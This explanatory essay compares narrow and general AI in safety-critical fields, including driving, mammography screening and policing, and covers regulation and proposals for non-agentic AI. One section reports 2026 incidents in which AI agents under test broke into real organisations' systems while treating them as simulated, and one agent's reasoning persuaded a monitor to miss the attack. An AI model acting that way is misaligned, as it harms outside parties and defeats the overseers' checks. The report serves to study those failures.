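The car industry's main functional safety standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers systems that work as designed but meet a situation they can't handle, or that people misuse in foreseeable ways. Much of what went wrong in Tempe was of this type. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles. These documents are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. According to Ghalan and colleagues, such standards assume that engineers can list a system's possible failures, which is hardest for the end-to-end models that drive best.

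The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed an approach called learning assurance. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), developers must define an operational design domain for the machine-learning part of a system and use it to guide how they select, collect and prepare the data. EASA opened a consultation on draft specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025.

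A retrained model may no longer behave as it did in the tests that regulators relied on to approve it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a medical device manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan", for which it issued final guidance in December 2024. The plan lists the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. For example, a plan might cover retraining for a new scanner but not use on children, which would need a separate review.

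The EU's AI Act ties its duties for high-risk systems to their "intended purpose", meaning the use, context and conditions that the provider specifies. Providers must manage the risks of that use, train on suitably representative data, allow for human oversight and monitor the system after sale. Most of these duties do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own safety laws. The high-risk duties were originally to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

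The National Academies committee notes that many safety standards do not directly address machine learning and that some prohibit certain uses of it. The committee concluded in 2025 that regulators and industry still need new standards, regulations and testing methods.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence for using narrow AI within checked limits comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported screening. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the standard group. In the AI-supported group, software scored each mammogram for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

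Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026. AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, and produced no more false alarms. In the interim results, radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI support.

Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI-supported group, with 82 cases against 93. The difference was not statistically significant and could easily be due to chance. But the trial mainly aimed to show that the new method was no worse on this measure, and it did.

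Each detection rate is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the ones diagnosed before the next screening. Radiologists using AI found 338 cancers at screening, and another 82 were diagnosed before the next one, so their rate was 338 / (338 + 82), or 80.5%. Radiologists in the standard group found 262 at screening. The AI-supported group therefore had 76 more cancers found at screening, but only 11 fewer diagnosed between screenings. Some of the extra cancers would probably have appeared at a later screening, in which case finding them early may have helped. Others may have been growing so slowly that they would never have caused harm.

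Screening suits this approach unusually well. Clinics take standard views of one part of the body with known equipment, so the software encounters far fewer unexpected situations than a self-driving car does. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the software never cleared a woman by itself. After an alarm, doctors had time to do more tests before deciding on treatment. Biopsies and later diagnoses also gave the researchers better evidence than another doctor's opinion of the same image would have.

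The trial tested one AI product with one type of mammography machine, and the radiologists had moderate to high experience. A clinic with different equipment or less experienced radiologists would need to check the results for itself. Hospitals that adopted Epic's first sepsis model could not rely on the accuracy its developer had reported, and the same could happen with the mammography product.

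### Surprises inside the domain and the cost of restrictions

A company can decide where to use its system, but it cannot keep unusual things out of that area. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses traffic signs as an example. A car built for Europe may fail to recognise some European signs, either because they are rare and its model saw too few examples, or because of how the developers trained the model. Checking that the car is in Europe and the weather is good would not reveal either problem.

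Even checking the stated limits can be difficult. Satellite positioning can show that a car is on a permitted road, but detecting fog may require a camera and another learned model, which can also make mistakes. The National Academies committee also recommends detectors for unfamiliar objects, but developers can test these only on examples they already have. Nobody can confirm before deployment that those examples represent the unfamiliar objects the system will encounter. Claims that any behaviour within specified bounds will be safe also depend on assumptions that are hard to validate and may stop being true, according to *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022).

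Safety engineers can reply that they aim to reduce the risk to a tolerable level, not to eliminate surprises, and that a smaller domain with independent safeguards should make surprises rarer and less harmful. This is a good answer if they can show how large the remaining risk is. The National Academies committee recommends much of the method but does not think current machine-learning components meet safety-critical standards, because developers cannot guarantee consistent performance throughout the domain.

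Each restriction also makes the system less useful. Suppose 40% of taxi trips are at night, 10% are in rain and 5% pass through roadworks, and that these conditions occur independently. A robotaxi that avoids all three can accept only 51% of trips (0.6 × 0.9 × 0.95). It may still have to stop partway through some of those trips if rain starts unexpectedly. Engineers can instead have a conventional system take over whenever the AI reaches a safety threshold, but Ullrich and colleagues note that this limits what the AI can do.

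How much people lose when a system is restricted depends on what happens outside its domain. If screening software cannot assess a mammogram, two radiologists can read it as they did before, and the woman loses little. A driverless car has no ready substitute, and its passengers may be left at the side of a motorway.

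## The view that broader training handles what narrow systems miss

Supporters of foundation models prefer to train a system more broadly rather than restrict where it can operate. They expect a model trained on photographs and descriptions of burning cars to respond sensibly the first time it encounters one on the road.

Alex Kendall, chief executive of the British self-driving company Wayve, argues in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that every drive includes something new. On the day of the interview, his car met a road worker unrolling something like a carpet at a pedestrian crossing and had to judge whether it could pass without yielding. Kendall says no training set will contain every such scene, so a safe car has to generalise. Cummings and Marcus would agree about the training set, but they doubt that learning from examples can enable a car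 to generalise.

### Pretraining on text and captions

A language model treats text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During self-supervised pretraining, it estimates the probability of each token from the ones before it. The loss is

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over every token t

This is the penalty used to train a classifier, applied to each token in turn. To lower it over billions of sentences, such as "The road was flooded, so the driver turned around", the model has to learn regularities about floods and drivers as well as grammar.

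Knowing about floods from text does not enable a model to recognise one in a photograph. In 2021 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI connected the two in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, which introduced a model called CLIP. They collected 400 million images from the internet with the text that accompanied them. One network turns an image into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and a second network turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Training compares every image in a batch with every caption in it, and the loss for image i is

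Lᵢ = −log [ e^(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σ e^(sᵢⱼ/τ) ], summed over every caption j in the batch

Here sᵢⱼ measures how closely the vectors of image i and caption j point in the same direction, and sᵢᵢ is the value for image i and its own caption. The number τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. A corresponding loss measures how well the model picks the right image for each caption, and training reduces the average of the two losses.

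The trained model can recognise a class from a description alone. Suppose engineers want to detect people pushing bicycles, as in the Tempe crash, but have no labelled pictures of them. They write three descriptions: "a person pushing a bicycle", "a person riding a bicycle" and "an empty road". If a photograph's similarities to these are 0.28, 0.26 and 0.24, and τ is 0.01, the probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 2%, and the model picks the first. The model would still assign one of these three descriptions to a photograph of a runaway horse, but engineers can add a class for horses by writing another description instead of labelling thousands of photographs.

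CLIP matched ResNet-50, a standard network from 2015, on ImageNet without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that ResNet-50 was trained on. Radford and colleagues also found that CLIP was weak at reading German traffic signs, judging the distance to the nearest car and finding tumours in lymph-node tissue. The internet captions it learned from rarely mention such details. Newer models are far better, but a very large training set can still lack what a particular safety-critical task needs.

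### How language models entered driving

Waymo's engineers first adopted the training method of language models and later the models themselves. Vanhoucke's *Foundation models For autonomous driving* describes MotionLM, a 2023 Waymo model that treats the paths of road users as sentences and small movements as the words. It learns to predict the next movement from unlabelled recordings of traffic.

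EMMA, a later research model adapted from Google's Gemini, turned camera images and a text instruction such as "turn left" into a path. Vanhoucke also gives an example of the understanding such vision-language models offer. Given a photograph of an overturned car blocking streetcar tracks, one model generated advice that the driver slow down, follow emergency workers' instructions and consider another route.

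EMMA was not ready for commercial use. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains that the model reasoned poorly about space and needed a lot of computing power. Models that generate their answers one token at a time can also be slow, and their response times vary. Delays matter in driving because a car at 30 mph travels 27 metres in two seconds.

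### Waymo's foundation model

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, published in December 2025, describes the system in the company's commercial cars, which combines a fast network with a slower one. The fast network, a "sensor fusion encoder", merges data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with lasers. It locates the objects around the car and describes each in numbers. Engineers once chose what to record about each object, such as its speed or whether its indicator was on, but training now determines most of this.

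The slower part is a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Gemini and fine-tuned on its own driving data. It is meant for rare scenes whose meaning matters more than their geometry. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the next lane is clear, the fast encoder may correctly find room to pass, but the vision-language model can add a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route. A third network, the "world decoder", combines the outputs of both to predict what other road users will do and propose a path.

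Waymo first trains large "teacher" versions of these networks, which are too big to run in a car. It then trains smaller "student" models to reproduce the teachers' outputs, a process called distillation. Waymo says the students keep the teachers' superior performance, but it gives no figures for rare scenes, where a small model might lose the most. A separate layer in the car checks each proposed path before the car follows it.

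The same foundation model also provides a simulator and a "critic". The critic searches driving records for poor behaviour, and Waymo generates better alternatives as training data. Waymo then trains the driver model in the simulator by reinforcement learning, and the critic checks whether the poor behaviour has gone.

Waymo adapted Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model pretrained on a large and varied collection of videos, to simulate situations its cars have never encountered. Engineers can describe a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac or an elephant in words, and the simulator generates both camera images and lidar readings. But Waymo can compare simulated lidar with real readings only for scenes its cars have encountered, and someone still has to request the unusual scenes.

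Sharing one foundation model also creates a risk. If the model lacks some knowledge about a hazard, the driver may mishandle it, the simulator may depict it wrongly and the critic may overlook the mistake.

### End-to-end driving at Tesla and Wayve

Tesla and Wayve describe their systems as single networks that turn sensor data directly into driving actions. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, argues for this design in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. He says driving is full of small value judgements, such as whether to steer around a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. A network can learn these trade-offs from human drivers, so programmers don't have to put a number on each discomfort and risk. Elluswamy says Tesla's fleet supplies the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day.

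Wayve relies more on variety, training on data from many countries, vehicles and combinations of sensors. Kendall told Sequoia Capital that journalists rode in its car in Tokyo four months after the company first drove there. Wayve also trains models to predict how a scene will develop. Kendall credits this for behaviour that nobody programmed, such as edging forward at a turn until the car can see past an obstruction.

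People still supervise Wayve's system in service. Wayve launched supervised rides with Uber in London in September (Wayve, 2026), and Popa (2026) reports in *Mercedes-Benz is putting a British AI driver into its production cars* that Mercedes will use the system for driving assistance, not autonomy. A smooth supervised drive in an unfamiliar city is evidence of generalisation, but it does not show how often the car would crash without a person ready to take over.

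### NVIDIA's Alpamayo

The chip maker NVIDIA also considers rare, complex situations the hardest problem for driverless cars. Its paper *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and produces text and a path. From two seconds of video, the model identifies what matters in the scene, writes out a driving decision and the reason for it, and plans roughly the next six seconds. A smaller network turns the plan into a path the car can physically follow. In road tests the whole process took 99 milliseconds, during which a car at 30 mph travels 1.3 metres.

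NVIDIA compared the model with a version that planned paths without giving reasons. On difficult cases, the reasoning model planned up to 12% more accurately. In simulation, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. The written reasons also help engineers investigate mistakes, but they are not always a reliable account of why the car acted as it did. A later stage of training made the reasons and actions 37% more consistent, so the two must often have disagreed beforehand.

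Alpamayo 2 Super, a much larger model with 34 billion parameters, followed in August 2026. NVIDIA tested it on 1,434 difficult recorded scenes by having it propose six paths for each. The closest of the six was on average 0.911 metres from the path the real car took, compared with 0.916 metres for the smaller Alpamayo 1.5 Nano. This measure is generous because a car has to choose one path without knowing which is closest. In simulation, where a model's choices affect what happens next, the larger model scored 1.50 and the smaller one 1.37, but the margins of error overlap. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 beat both on NVIDIA's test of reasoning about driving, which suggests that broad knowledge helps a model explain a scene but does not show that GPT-5.5 could steer a car.

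Alpamayo 2 Super is also too large to run in a car, so NVIDIA distils it into a model of about 2 billion parameters. According to Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), NVIDIA's design runs this model alongside a conventional driving system, and a third component chooses between their paths.

### Waymo's case against a single network

In August 2026 Waymo argued that a single end-to-end model is not enough. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says engineers can't easily see how such a model reaches a decision. Waymo therefore insists on a separate layer that checks every path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo finds vision-language models valuable for interpreting unusual scenes, such as a police officer's hand signals at a crash, but too slow and too poor at judging space to control a car.

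Srikanth Thirumalai, who wrote the post, told Axios that even the best models still hallucinate, and that a car cannot refresh the page and try again. He said that Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they did not meet its safety standard at the scale at which it operates. Waymo has not published the comparison alongside the claim. The company also has a commercial interest in the argument, since strict standards would favour the company with the longest record.

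A layered system is easier to test one part at a time. If engineers know which objects are in a scene, they can check whether the sensor fusion encoder found them all. With a single network, they may see only that the car took a bad path.

In July, Wayve's vice president of AI, Vijay Badrinarayanan, said in Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026) that pre-programmed safety logic becomes brittle in situations its programmers did not predict. He argues that human drivers stay safe by becoming more cautious when they don't know what will happen next. Kendall told Sequoia Capital that combining a learned system with hand-written rules often produces the worst of both. He also thinks it naive to expect engineers to trace a complex machine's decision to a single line of code, though he says they now have good tools for understanding these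 networks. The technology chief of Nissan, one of Wayve's customers, calls the system the most advanced but says it is difficult to see how it makes decisions.

Wayve's objection is stronger against some rules than others. If a lorry breaks down beside a solid centre line, a check that forbids crossing the line will trap the car behind the lorry unless someone has written an exception. A rule against driving into solid objects needs far fewer exceptions and applies just as well in a strange scene as in a familiar one, but it works only if the car detects the object. Waymo says its world decoder produces both the path and signals for checking it, so the check may miss some of what the main system misses.

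The two designs are also closer than the companies' arguments suggest. Waymo's checking layer uses AI, and Waymo trains its main networks together, so that an error in the final path can correct the earlier stages. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo points out that "end-to-end" describes this way of training and does not require a single component. Understanding AI notes that Wayve's diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", although Wayve has published few details about it. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Claims Journal that he would not call either approach safer. The remaining dispute is over how much of the evidence for safety has to come from outside the main network.

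### What people still supply

Broad training removes the largest labelling job, but people still produce the data. When a network learns to imitate drivers, each driver's steering and braking serve as the label for the scene, even when they reflect bad habits. NVIDIA's annotators therefore had to remove clips of illegal or unsafe driving before they labelled the rest.

Developers also need carefully prepared examples for fine-tuning. *Alpamayo-R1* treats human-checked explanations, about 10% of the total, as essential, while models such as GPT-5 write the rest. NVIDIA's annotators watched two seconds of video and listed anything that might affect the driving. Then they watched the next six seconds, identified the car's decision and explained it using only the factors on their list. This order kept them from explaining a decision with something that happened after it. They chose from 15 kinds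 of decision, such as yielding or changing lanes, so people still had to draw up a list of classes, although the classes were actions instead of objects.

A model trained only by imitation can behave in ways people dislike. Vanhoucke describes a further training stage in which Waymo uses rankings of possible paths to make the preferred ones more likely. In one example, a traffic model came too close to a pedestrian before this training and yielded afterwards. Developers can infer some preferences from recorded driving, so they need fewer ratings.

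Reinforcement learning requires someone to decide what to reward. Alpamayo-R1's reward combines the quality of the reasoning, its agreement with the action and the quality of the path. Waymo tunes its critic to account for safety, traffic law, progress and comfort. Deciding how much discomfort to accept for a small reduction in risk is the same kind of judgement as deciding how heavily a loss function should penalise a missed pedestrian.

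Labelled test sets are the hardest input to remove. NVIDIA used GPT-5 to grade automatically written explanations, but it had to check those grades against human ones, which they matched 92% of the time. NVIDIA also says Alpamayo 2 Super can cut months of labelling to days, but it measured the quality of those labels against expert annotations of 8,000 clips.

### Learning to drive in a new city

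Companies usually adapt their driving models to each new city using data collected from human drivers there. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether a simulator could replace that data. They first trained a driving model to imitate people in 3,200 short scenes from Boston. Then they built a simulator of Singapore from its lane maps, speed limits and traffic density. The simulator produced 25,600 scenes by placing cars on the roads and giving each one a destination.

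Copies of the model drove all the cars and learned by reinforcement learning, a method called self-play. A car earned 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road. To keep the driving humanlike, the researchers added a penalty for departing from the Boston model:

D = Σ p_old(a) × log [p_old(a) / p_new(a)], summed over every possible action a

If the old model chose one of two actions 90% of the time, reducing that to 80% gives a D of about 0.04, while reducing it to 10% gives 1.76. The researchers multiplied D by 0.08, so the model could still make large changes where the reward justified them, and some were necessary because people in Singapore drive on the left.

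| Method | Reached destination in Singapore | Realism score |
|---|---|---|
| Boston model, unchanged | 42% | 0.68 |
| Imitation of 3,200 Singapore scenes | 55% | 0.70 |
| Self-play on Singapore maps | 87% to 94% | 0.76 to 0.77 |
| Recorded human driving, converted to the simulator's actions | 88% | 0.81 |

The realism score measures similarity to human driving in Singapore. The range for self-play covers versions that favour either realism or reaching the destination. Converting human paths into the simulator's coarse steps probably introduced errors, so self-play's top success rate does not mean it drives better than people.

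Most of the improvement came from staying on the road. The Boston model left the road in 36% of attempts before self-play and 0.9% after, while collisions fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. Using the local map was essential, since extra self-play in Boston helped much less. Without the initial imitation, cars nearly always reached their destinations but drove less like humans. Adding human driving data from Singapore helped only modestly more. Self-play also worked well for transfers from Singapore to Boston and Pittsburgh.

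The method therefore replaces local demonstrations with a map and a reward, but still depends on human driving from the first city. Wang and colleagues do not claim the result is ready for real roads. Their simulator bypassed object recognition, and maps leave out local customs and some parking areas. Waymo funded the first author.

The study also provides little evidence that broad knowledge helps, because its model specialized in driving and had no pretraining on text or internet images. For large foundation models, Wang and colleagues cite Wayve, whose model transferred directly to cities similar to those in its training data but needed local demonstrations where traffic was very different. How well broad training protects against unfamiliar conditions has to be measured.

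### The parallel case in medicine

Michael Moor, Oishi Banerjee and colleagues made a similar argument for medicine in *Foundation models for generalist medical artificial intelligence* (2023). They proposed models that would interpret scans, laboratory results and patient records together, and take on new tasks that a doctor describes in ordinary language. Ekin Tiu and colleagues had already applied CLIP's method to chest X-rays in 2022, using the reports that radiologists routinely write as captions. To look for pneumonia, their model compared an X-ray with the phrases "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". It performed about as well as radiologists on a test of five conditions without training on images labelled for those conditions, though radiologists still had to label the test images.

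## The view that general systems bring greater risks than narrow ones

Critics of general systems worry that people will use them for untested tasks, and also about how much harm a capable system could do if it went wrong. A doctor, for example, can give a general model a new task just by describing it, even if nobody has tested the model on that task. Either problem can arise without the other. A model that only writes summaries may be hard to test but unable to act on anything, while a system that controls the pumps in a waterworks could do great damage even after thorough tests.

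### The evidence that comes from building a narrow tool

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that building a narrow tool produces much of the evidence for its safety. Their main example is British policing. To build software that estimates whether someone will reoffend, developers have to define reoffending, collect past cases with known outcomes and choose a measure of error. By the time the tool works, they know how often it is wrong and can check whether it errs more often for one ethnic group than another. The work is also slow and expensive, so police forces adopt few such tools and auditors have a chance of keeping up.

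With a general model, a police force can skip all of this. An officer need only write a prompt to have the model summarise a witness statement or sort reports of children at risk. The high-risk duties in the EU's AI Act depend on an intended purpose, so the Act is harder to apply to a model supplied without one. Relins and Birks think the shift to general models undermines four kinds of assurance.

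| | Narrow tool, such as a risk score | General model, such as one that summarises case files |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | developers compare each answer with a known outcome | many summaries are acceptable, and one can mislead even if every sentence is true |
| Bias | auditors compare error rates between groups | the bias may lie in the wording, with one group "aggressive" and another "distressed" |
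| Explanation | engineers vary the inputs to see which ones change the score | the model writes plausible reasons that may not be the real ones |
| Accountability | an officer weighs the score with other information | the model does the officer's analysis and presents it persuasively |

Measurement can fall short even where it should be easiest. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study by Rein in which AI-written programs that passed automatic tests were often unfit for use. They also cite experiments with nearly 77,000 people, in which techniques that made language models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

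Evidence about general models is also hard to reuse. Other police forces can learn something about similar systems from a study of one facial recognition system, because the task is the same. But a study of how well a general model summarises witness statements is little guide to how well it would sort emergency calls, and the supplier may soon replace the model with a new version.

Police guidance usually relies on expert evaluation and human review as safeguards. Relins and Birks argue that experts have no agreed criteria for judging these systems, and that proper review removes most of the benefit. Suppose an officer needs 45 minutes to read a case file and 15 to summarise it. If a model writes the summary, an officer who reads the whole file to check it saves at most 15 minutes. One who reads only the summary saves nearly an hour but cannot notice what it leaves out.

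Limiting general models to "low-stakes" work may not help, because a supervisor may rely on a routine summary when deciding whether a child is in danger. Relins and Birks therefore want police forces to choose a narrow tool wherever one can do the job. They also call for a pause on operational police use of general models until researchers have developed suitable tests and gathered results.

The argument is strongest for open-ended writing. If a force asks a model only whether a report mentions a knife, it can check the answers against labels on 10,000 reports and get the same statistical guarantee as for any classifier. Relins and Birks would still call this general-purpose AI, because they think the distinction depends on the model and not on how a supplier packages it. Their view has some merit, since the force doesn't control the training data or the supplier's updates, and the model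 might mistake a sentence in a report for an instruction. These problems are reasons to repeat the test regularly, but they don't make the measured error rate meaningless.

Relins and Birks also hold that if a general model performs even one step, the whole system is general for assurance purposes. By that rule, Waymo's robotaxi is a general system because it uses a vision-language model. The rule rightly requires Waymo to account for that model's possible errors, but it makes no allowance for the separate layer that checks every path or for the fact that the car can only drive.

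Relins and Birks acknowledge that building a narrow tool does not guarantee good evidence. Epic's first sepsis model had a defined task, a dataset and a measure of success, yet it performed poorly in Michigan. Still, the fixed task made the failure easy to demonstrate, because outside researchers could compare the model's scores with the patients' records.

### What an agent can do that a classifier cannot

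A classifier that chooses between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "pedestrian" can misclassify a pedestrian in only two ways, and engineers can plan for both. An agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions to pursue a goal, often using tools such as a web browser. If an agent has 20 possible actions at each step, a task of 50 steps has 20⁵⁰ (about 10⁶⁵) possible sequences of actions. The real number is far larger because many tools accept any text as input.

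Hazard analysis normally starts from a list of a system's possible outputs, but nobody can list everything an agent might output. Engineers can instead restrict the agent's permissions. As long as the restriction holds, an agent that can read patients' records but not change them cannot alter a prescription, however badly it reasons.

### Agents that attacked real systems in 2026

In 2026, several AI agents being tested acted on systems outside the test. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an exercise and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

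Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on July 30 that the company's Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. A fourth incident came to light in August. Anthropic analysed the cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The models' instructions described their environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The tests ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its released models, and the instructions did not state which systems were off limits.

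Anthropic had at first seen the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models kept stating that their surroundings were simulated. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault. It examined three of them closely:

- Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated despite considerable evidence that they were real. When researchers showed fresh copies of the model individual pieces of that evidence, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Making the evidence clearer barely changed the original model's actions, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous.
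- An internal research model checked whether the internet was real and decided that it was a replica of the whole internet. It later realised its mistake and stopped. In most reruns, however, it continued the attack.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it had the same name as the fictional target.

Anthropic identified two faults, biased reasoning about the evidence and a reckless willingness to cause harm to finish the task. They correspond to the two quantities in the braking rule, the probability of harm and the threshold for acting on it. Suppose a model starts with a 1% probability that its target is real, then sees two independent signs that are each ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Together, the signs raise the odds from 1/99 to 100/99, a probability of about 50%.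 A model that still puts it at 1% is misjudging the evidence. But if attacking a real company is 999 times as bad as abandoning an exercise, the model should stop at any probability above 0.1%, so continuing would be reckless even if 1% were the right estimate.

In some ways these incidents resemble a narrow system's failure in new conditions. Anthropic had never tested its models on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution, much as Uber's software did not account for people crossing mid-block. Treating everything in an exercise as simulated may also have been a shortcut that was correct whenever the exercise really was isolated. That explanation is unproven, because Anthropic found no single cause in the models' training.

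The weather networks trained without strong cyclones lacked the information they needed, whereas the Claude models had good evidence and discounted it. The agents also remained skilful after misjudging their situation. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and when one approach failed, Mythos 5 looked for another. A car that misclassifies a pedestrian may correct itself with the next image, but an agent can base a long series of actions on the same false belief.

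The agents' reasoning could also weaken a safeguard. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning convinced it that the environment was simulated. Sensors can also fail together, as when heavy rain disables both a camera and a radar, but that kind of failure does not involve persuasion. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour in Anthropic's tests.

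The incidents do not show that agents often attack outsiders in ordinary use. The models were following instructions to carry out a cyberattack, and Anthropic found that they never pursued a goal beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they had done. The company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, but only 9.2 million of them showed possible signs of internet access, so the search is less reassuring than the total suggests. In a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was.

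### Proposals to keep powerful AI narrow or non-agentic

Some researchers want the benefits of advanced AI without building general agents. Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* proposes "Comprehensive AI Services", a large collection of systems that each perform a bounded task with limited time and resources. Some of these services would develop new ones, so the collection could eventually cover almost any task without one system pursuing goals across all of them. Drexler separates what a system knows from what it does. For example, a translation service needs broad knowledge of the world, but its only task is to return a translation.

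Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, makes a similar case in the essay Keep The Future Human. Aguirre defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and wants developers to avoid systems that have all three. Aguirre instead favors "Tool AI", which people can control, and thinks it could provide almost everything they want from AGI. A robotaxi is skilled and autonomous but does only one job, so it would still count as a tool.

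Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues propose building general AI without agency. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and answers questions but does not pursue goals. One part would generate theories about the world, and another would use them to answer questions and estimate the uncertainty of its answers.

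Such a system could also act as a guardrail on agents by estimating the probability that each proposed action would cause harm and blocking any action whose probability exceeded a limit. The limit would have to be very low. Even with accurate estimates and a limit of one in a million, an agent that took 10,000 actions could have a total risk of up to about 1%. If the guardrail, like the agent, mistook a real company for a simulated one, it might approve the attack.

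### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would put limits of this kind into US law. The bill sorts systems by what they can do and by how much computation was used to train them.

| System | Treatment under the bill |
|---|---|
| Beats people at most cognitive tasks, or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment | permanent ban |
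| Has any one of six "precursor" traits | ban on developing, possessing, funding or deploying it |
| Took at least 10²⁵ operations to train | pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and rules |
| Everything else | no pause |

After the pause, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026) and federal approval before deploying it (Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''*, 2026). The precursor traits include the ability to automate AI research, to get around restrictions and hack into computers, and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists a system's ability to deceive people and to modify its own functions.

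The bill's boundaries do not match the distinction between narrow and general AI. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes six operations per parameter for every token of data. A chatbot with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need 9 × 10²⁴ operations and so fall outside the pause, although it can attempt a wide range of tasks. A driving model with 34 billion parameters, the size of NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super, would reach the threshold only after about 49 trillion tokens. A narrow model that designs toxic molecules might have the weapons trait even though it performs a single task. The bill mainly separates dangerous or powerful systems from others, which is arguably a better aim for a safety law than banning generality.

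Small changes in the bill's wording could greatly change which systems it covers. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance, while Stan describes the bill as covering those that exceed it. The summary also included systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill would ban systems for what they could do, not for any harm they have done. The sponsors have said that current models can hack into computers and automate research, so by their description the bill would outlaw AI that leading companies already make. But licensing rules for dangerous technology commonly apply before anyone is hurt, and Casar told Roll Call that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments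 based on each company's tolerance for risk. The bill has not become law, and Fortune considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Reason reports that in November Casar called for a "skinny bill" against AI that builds better AI.

### Whether tools would remain tools

Narrow parts can combine into something that behaves like a general agent. A program could prompt a language model for a plan, pass each step to a tool that carries it out, and return the results to the model to get the next plan. The model only produces text and each tool does one job, but the combined system acts in the world. Someone could do the same with a Scientist AI by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and then taking that action. People can also take the place of the tools if they carry out a system's recommendations without checking them. A safety case for Drexler's services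 would therefore have to cover how the services are connected as well as each service on its own.

Economic pressure also favours agents. In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen argues that a system that acts on its own will be worth more than one that only advises. Suppose a task has 500 steps of one second each. An agent finishes in about eight minutes, but if a person spends a minute approving each step, the task takes about eight and a half hours. Branwen adds that agents can also become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use their computing time.

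If this is right, a company that voluntarily keeps its AI as a tool may lose business to one that does not. Supporters of a ban can accept this argument, since it explains why they want binding rules. Safety-critical industries already have such rules to some extent, because regulators forbid cheaper designs that do not meet the required standard. A rule for software would be harder to enforce where a customer can write a short program that turns a permitted tool into an agent.

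Defenders of general models can also point out that narrow systems cannot understand instructions. Engineers have to alter or retrain a pedestrian classifier to prepare it for a parade, or a sepsis model to account for a laboratory's change to a blood test. A general model can read a warning about either event and may work out what to do differently, which could prevent some failures that a narrow system would repeat.

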